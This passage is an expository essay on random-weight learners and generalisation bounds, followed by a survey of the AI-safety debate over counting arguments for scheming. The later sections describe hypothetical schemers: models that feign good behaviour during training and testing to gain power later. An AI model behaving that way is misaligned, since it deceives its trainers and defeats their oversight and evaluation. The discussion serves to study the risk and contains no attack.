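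### A model in which width ruins the result

All the theorems so far give upper bounds on the error or show that it approaches a moderate value. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that in one model, Guess and Check becomes useless as the network gets wider. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns combine to produce all of it. In a table of rank one, each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column.

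The learner builds its own table by multiplying weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them. The number of matrices is the depth, and their inner dimension is the width. Guess and Check redraws all the weights until the squared error on the measured sums falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers then test the table only on sums orthogonal to all the measured ones, which is equivalent to measuring off-training-set error.

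A two-by-two table shows why width matters. With two weight matrices and a width of one (narrower than the theorem allows), the table has rank one, so any three nonzero entries determine the fourth. As the width grows, each entry becomes a sum of more random products, and the four entries behave more like independent normal variables. At large widths, three of them therefore give almost no information about the fourth.

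The theorem is that, as the width goes to infinity, the probability that a network has low test error given that it fits the data well approaches the probability without that condition. In that limit, checking random weights against the data is no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. The proof covers odd activation functions, meaning those with f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh, and also networks with no activation function. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. For networks of depth two with no activation function, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds if the measurements are suitable. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first case in which gradient descent has been proved to beat Guess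 and Check.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, so the resulting table is close to rank one. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the true table has rank one, the probability that Guess and Check's test error exceeds a constant multiple of the training threshold falls at least as fast as one over the depth. The theorem assumes networks without activation functions, normally distributed weights, and measurements that roughly preserve the size of low-rank tables. Unlike the width theorem, it also assumes that every random table is rescaled to a standard size.

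They tested both effects on tables with five rows and five columns, using 15 measurements and eight runs for each setting. With two weight matrices, Guess and Check got worse as the width increased, until it was no better than an unchecked random draw, while gradient descent did well at every width. With the width fixed at five, Guess and Check improved as the depth increased to ten, and its results approached those of gradient descent. The pattern was similar for leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover, although gradient descent did less well. With ordinary ReLU, Guess and Check needed too many draws to find a fit.

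The width theorem keeps the training threshold fixed as the width grows, so a strict enough threshold at each width might still make Guess and Check generalise. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and rule it out only under much stronger assumptions.

### Continuous weights and deep lifting

The counting argument of Buzaglo and colleagues fails when weights can take any value in an interval, because each copy of the teacher needs certain weights to have exact values, and a random draw produces those with probability zero. Buzaglo and colleagues solved this only for networks with one hidden layer, by assuming that the training inputs keep a minimum distance from the boundaries at which the teacher's units switch. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) gives a proof for ReLU networks of any depth.

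Their student has width $W$ and depth $D$, and the teacher has width $w$ and depth $d$. Each weight of the student is uniform between $-M$ and $M$, and the student counts as fitting the data if every output is within a tolerance $\tau$ of its label. The error is the probability that the output for a new input is off by more than $\tau$. If the teacher is within $\tau/2$ of the target everywhere, then with high probability the error is at most of order

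$$\frac{wdWD}{m},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs.

The proof uses a construction that Madhow and Wang call deep lifting. They first extend the teacher to depth $D$ by adding layers that pass its signal on unchanged, then place it in the student. For example, the teacher might have five units per layer and the student 1,000.

1. The weights among the five teacher units stay within a small distance of the teacher's own weights.
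2. The weights from the five teacher units to the 995 surplus units stay close to zero, and the biases of the surplus units stay close to $-M$. The input to each surplus unit is then negative, so ReLU sets its output to zero.
3. The 995,000 weights that lead out of the surplus units into the next layer can take any value, since they only multiply zeros.

Each layer therefore restricts only 5,000 weights and 1,000 biases, which explains the factor $wW$ in the bound. Every restricted value can vary within a small interval, so the copies now have positive volume.

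How small the intervals must be depends on how stable the teacher is. Madhow and Wang's condition, structured stability, requires that the signals inside the teacher stay below a fixed size and that small changes to its weights change its output by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the change. In a teacher that doubles its signal in every layer, a small error in the first layer also doubles each time, so the allowed intervals must shrink exponentially with the teacher's depth. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the interval length, this adds the factor $d$. A more stable teacher can avoid most of this factor.

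For a student with 20 layers of 1,000 units and a teacher with three layers of five units, $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the student has about 19 million weights. But the logarithmic factors are large. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, $M=1$ and a tolerance of 0.001, the bound becomes meaningful only at about 8.4 million examples times the unspecified constant.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change $k$ of the labels by a limited amount after seeing the inputs. The error against the true target is then at most of order

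$$\frac{W(wD+k)d}{m}.$$

As in the proof by Harel and colleagues, the substitute teacher includes a part that memorises the wrong labels. Here this part adds a narrow spike to the output at each corrupted input, handling about $k/D$ of these inputs per layer. The student must be wide enough to hold this part, and $M$ must grow with the data so that the spikes can be narrow enough. The spikes are only a device for the proof, and the random network need not contain any.

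This guarantee is much weaker than the one for binary weights. If the wrong labels are a constant share of the data, the bound is roughly that share times the width $W$. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 1,000, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem by Harel and colleagues gives an error of about 2% for independent 1% noise at any width, provided the data set is large enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

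Madhow and Wang show that a guarantee is also possible when the target is a smooth function rather than a network, because small networks can approximate it closely enough. However, the guarantee may improve extremely slowly with more data. If we know only that a function of ten variables has limited steepness, the bound on the average error falls as $m^{-1/21}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, so halving it takes about two million times as much data. If such a function has bounded derivatives up to order 20, the bound falls as $m^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes four times as much.

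### Whether the width results conflict

The table compares the main assumptions and results.

| Source | Random draw | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Weights with $Q$ possible values | A narrow network of the same depth | Low error with enough data |
| Berchenko | Large AND/OR trees | A small formula | Better than chance with enough data |
| Harel and colleagues | Binary weights, at least 16 layers | A small network with flipped labels | Error near $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ |
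| Alexander and colleagues, width | Products of wide matrices | A low-rank table | No better than an unchecked draw |
| Alexander and colleagues, depth | Products of many matrices | A rank-one table | Low error |
| Madhow and Wang | Continuous weights, ReLU | A function close to a small network | Error of order $wdWD/m$ |

Madhow and Wang guarantee a low error for a network of any fixed width if there is enough data, whereas Alexander and colleagues keep the data fixed and increase the width. These results are compatible because, for a fixed amount of data, the error bounds by Buzaglo's group and by Madhow and Wang rise with width. They eventually exceed 100% and then no longer rule out chance-level performance.

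But a rising upper bound doesn't show that the error rises. Peleg and Hein found that width hardly affected Guess and Check on real images, and the infinitely wide networks of Mingard and colleagues did well on handwritten digits. The test in the table model is unusually hard for wide networks. Alexander and colleagues test only on sums orthogonal to the measured ones, and with the activation functions the theorem covers, an infinitely wide random network without biases gives independent outputs for orthogonal inputs. Images of digits are far from orthogonal, so a wide network's outputs for a new digit and a similar training digit remain correlated.

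The depth results differ for another reason. Madhow and Wang's bound gets worse with depth, and Peleg and Hein measured lower accuracy in deeper networks. But in the table model, depth helps because it pushes random tables towards rank one, which is the target's rank. The theorem doesn't cover targets of higher rank, where depth would presumably help less.

Every positive result in the table assumes a simple target, and almost no functions are simple in this sense. With 20 input bits there are $2^{20}$ inputs, or about a million, and $2^{2^{20}}$ functions, a number with more than 315,000 digits. The teachers with three hidden units in the earlier example have about $10^{30}$ weight settings, so they can compute at most that many of these functions. A different architecture can't help much, because the probabilities $\tilde p$ of all the functions add up to one, so nearly all functions have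 a $\tilde p$ hardly larger than $2^{-2^{20}}$, if at all. For such a target, the bound is still about 0.69 with a million training examples, the same useless value as for the uniform random learner.

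## Uniform over what? The dispute over counting arguments since 2023

The uniform random learner is equally likely to pick any function that fits the data, while Guess and Check, in its simplest form, is equally likely to pick any weight setting that fits. Since 2023, the choice of what to count has been central to a dispute among AI safety researchers about whether advanced AI systems will deceive the people who train them. One side argues that far more goals would lead a system to deceive than not. The other replies that the same kind of counting leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks.

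### One task, several uniform draws

The classic difficulty with the principle of indifference is that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities that are to be equally likely, as Carnap's example of the coloured ball showed. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick a point at random on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

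The same thing happens with learners. In the earlier two-bit task, the training set contains 00, 01 and 10, all labelled 1, and only 11 is unseen. Two functions fit these labels, "always 1" and "not both bits are 1". The probability that 11 gets the label 1 is 1/2 if we count functions and 13/14 if we count the weight settings of a perceptron.

We can count programs by writing them as formulas made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each input of a gate can be the first bit $a$, the second bit $b$, the constant 1 or the output of another gate. There are 12 formulas with at most one gate, and three of them fit the training data. The constant 1 labels the input 11 as 1, but NAND(a, b) and NAND(b, a) label it 0, so the probability of a 1 is 1/3. With at most two gates there are 66 formulas, of which 21 fit, and 19 of those label 11 as 1. The second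 gate allows many roundabout ways of writing the constant, such as NAND(a, NAND(a, a)), but no new ways of writing "not both bits are 1".

| What is equally likely | Probability of label 1 for 11 | Expected error if the target is "always 1" | Expected error if the target is "not both bits are 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perceptron weights between −1 and 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
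| Formulas with at most one gate | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Formulas with at most two gates | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In every row the two errors average 0.5, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. But if the target is "always 1", a learner with an error of 0.2 does better than random functions and worse than random weights.

Even after we decide to count weights or programs, the probabilities still depend on the weight distribution or the formula language. If the perceptron's weights come from a normal distribution instead, the probability of a 1 rises from 0.93 to 0.95. If we remove the constant 1 from the formula language, the last two probabilities drop to 0 and 0.67.

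It is also hard to guess which functions take up most of the weight space. In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, one reader listed the inequalities that the perceptron's weights must satisfy for each function. "Always 1" needs four and "both bits are 1" needs only three, so the reader was surprised that "always 1" takes up 13 times as much space.

### The argument from the number of goals

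In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer's goal concerns the world beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards results.

The counting argument generalises from an example in which training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To get a high reward without scheming, the model has to want gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximise paperclips or staples over all time, since any such goal gives it a reason to collect coins for now.

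1. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
2. A schemer can get a high reward with any of a very wide range of goals, provided that scheming is a good strategy for achieving them.
3. There are therefore more schemers with a high reward than non-schemers with a high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

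Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't put most weight on it, because training may favour one kind of model over another regardless of how many there are of each. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner by counting restaurants. If Bob prefers Mexican food, it doesn't matter much if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility should be taken seriously. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for models that have goals and understand their own situation.

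Evan Hubinger had made a similar count in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, where he argued that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. He counted essentially one model with exactly the intended goals, and more models of the other kinds.

### The same count applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false, although they consider its premises stronger than those of the original. In this argument, a network has to compute a fairly specific function to be right on new inputs, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

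Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training data. They report that the share of these functions with a test accuracy above 50% was too small for standard software to calculate; using logarithms gives roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. The uniform random learner has an expected error of $1-1/19{,}999$, or 99.995%, whereas the real network generalised.

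The count could still be compatible with this if neural networks couldn't compute the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that they can. Researchers trained networks to fit the training set while rewarding them for getting a second set of images wrong. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but were right on less than 53% of new images, compared with 50% by chance and 98.5% after ordinary training. Some of these networks had weights close to those that ordinary training found.

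Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which they reject altogether. They write that dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way. The principle fails for other properties of a die. It would make every resting orientation equally likely, yet dice almost never come to rest on a corner. They apply the same criticism to the hazy argument, which they think only makes the list of possibilities vaguer. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

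Belrose and Pope also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of the principle, which applies only to variables that explain others. If a model had a separate component that contained its goal and drove its behaviour, this version would allow indifference between goals but not between functions, and the parallel with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a component. They expect a collection of learned habits, which people may or may not find useful to describe as a goal. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do help to explain what people do, such as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there.

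### Counting programs or weights instead

Hubinger answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He agreed that a counting argument "directly in function space" doesn't work, but said he had always meant counting programs or weight settings. If the training points lie on a line, only one function continues it, but many programs compute that function, because a short program leaves room for comments and other bits that do nothing. A count of programs therefore predicts that a learner will continue the line. The two-gate formulas above favour "always 1" for the same reason.

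This reply answers the overfitting objection to counting, but it less clearly supports the count of schemers. The apparent majority of schemers came from listing goals, and a goal describes what a model does rather than how many weight settings do it. One critic pointed out that even if only one function has exactly the intended goals, an unlimited number of weight settings can compute it.

The 2022 talk was ambiguous about this. Hubinger told a questioner that "model space" meant either weights or functions, and that the correspondence between them was "pretty close". The correspondence is far from close for the seven-bit network described earlier, where the estimated probabilities of individual functions span about 39 orders of magnitude.

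Belrose answered that "more weight settings lead to scheming" is an empirical claim that could easily be false. She suggested using the known mathematics of infinitely wide networks with random weights to make the argument properly. Hubinger liked the idea but said it is hard to draw conclusions about something like deception from such low-level properties. He also granted that nobody understands the weight space of real networks well enough to count over it effectively. The share of fitting weight settings that lead to scheming is well defined once the network and the way of drawing its weights are fixed, but neither of them had an estimate of it.

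In a later discussion of the same question below Belrose and Pope's essay, after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. In terms of counting, there are many specifications like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus", but only one that reads "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" is a shorter text than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits follow it in memory supply the goal.

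Another participant asked what counting still adds to the argument once simpler goals get more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. One reply was that counting is still legitimate if we weight each possibility by its probability. That is correct, but the argument then depends on those probabilities, which are what the dispute is about.

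In the discussion below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter tried to avoid choosing a measure by arguing that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of possibilities, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author suggested that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counts are some evidence, though weaker the further they are from how people actually train these systems.

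### A forecast and a zero point

The addition example shows that the uniform random learner does not correctly predict what training produces. Belrose and Pope also conclude that stochastic gradient descent does not draw even approximately uniformly from the functions that fit the training data.

The example is no objection to using the random learner as a baseline. An examiner who works out that guessing scores 50% on a true-or-false test isn't predicting that the pupils will guess, but finding a figure to compare their scores with. Similarly, comparing the addition network's accuracy with the random learner's 0.005% shows how much of that accuracy comes from inductive bias. The baseline doesn't need the principle of indifference either. The uniform random learner gives all fitting functions equal chances because it was designed to, just as a die was designed to give its faces equal chances.

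Researchers still have to choose what to count, but the choice has different consequences for forecasts and baselines. A forecast is right only if training produces functions in the proportions the forecast assumes. For a baseline, the choice determines which bias the comparison measures. If the target in the two-bit task is "always 1" and a trained perceptron always finds it, the perceptron beats random functions by 50 percentage points and random weights by 7. The 43-point difference comes from the perceptron's architecture and the range of its weights, and a comparison with random weights alone would not show it.

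Large volume does not fully explain good generalisation. Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether a network generalises well depends on the target and not just on the training data. They prefer simplicity bias because it is a property of the learning setup alone. However, simplicity bias explains low error only if the targets are simple.

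### What low error says about goals

As Carlsmith himself points out, even a very lopsided count is weak evidence about what training will produce. If there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal, training would need to supply only 100 bits of selection, which 100 updates could do if each ruled out half of the remaining goals. The addition network learned correct addition despite a far more lopsided count. Picking out correct addition from all the functions that fit the training data takes about 1.4 billion bits. The 992 examples supplied at most about 14,000 bits, which had already been used to narrow the functions to those that fit.

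The remaining bits came from inductive bias, which may or may not help against scheming. If schemers and non-schemers get equally high rewards, as the second premise allows, the reward can't supply the 100 bits in Carlsmith's example, so something else about training would have to favour one kind of model over the other.

Carlsmith looks for such a difference in the extra thinking a schemer has to do. He imagines a model that can take at most 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and a schemer that needs ten steps, about 0.1% of the total, to decide to play along. He estimates that a simpler goal would save at most about a millionth of the model's weights. He concludes that the extra computation probably hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, though he calls this a toy calculation. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when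 the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on subtle signs that it could get away with something. Both arguments are about the bias of training and don't depend on how many goals there are.

Belrose and Pope also used a flawed parallel with overfitting to try to discredit simplicity arguments for scheming. They argued that a simplicity bias should favour overfitting, because an overfitting network could compute something very simple outside the training set, such as a constant. But the whole function has to be simple, including the switch between training inputs and the rest. Suppose the target on the seven-bit system copies the fourth bit, and a function agrees with it on 64 random training strings but outputs 0 on all others. Describing this function requires specifying which of the 64 strings that the target labels 1 were in training. If 32 of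 them were, that takes about 61 bits on top of the target's own description.

The success of neural networks on test data doesn't show which goals training favours, because the test may not include the inputs on which the goals differ. In the seven-bit system, a function that differs from the target on a single string fits half of all training sets of 64 strings. When it fits, it is wrong on only one of the 64 unseen strings, an error of 1.6%. An overfitting function is wrong on many new inputs, so it is easy to catch with an ordinary test. But a schemer would behave well on nearly all test inputs, just as it did in training, and differ only where it had a real opportunity to gain power.

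Carlsmith made a similar point in his reply to Belrose and Pope. Getting from "training doesn't overfit" to "training doesn't produce schemers" requires naming a property that training favours and schemers lack. He argued that if the property is similar behaviour in training and testing, a schemer may have it too, since it pursues the same goal in both. He then extended the restaurant example. Suppose Bob's city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob went golfing. Counting leisure activities would have made the cinema the best guess, but that mistake tells us little about where Bob eats.

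The participant who had asked what the counting contributes cited some direct evidence about goals from an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just a few percent of training episodes fixed this. Countless other rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. So the bias of training can favour the intended goal when the examples distinguish it from the obvious alternative.

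Byrnes replied that the CoinRun agent was far too limited to scheme. He argued that an AI capable of long-term planning and deception could have any goal and still do well in training, because the best way to achieve any goal is to give the right answers for now. Adding more varied examples would then not separate the goals as it did in CoinRun. But he agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think that AI systems won't scheme.
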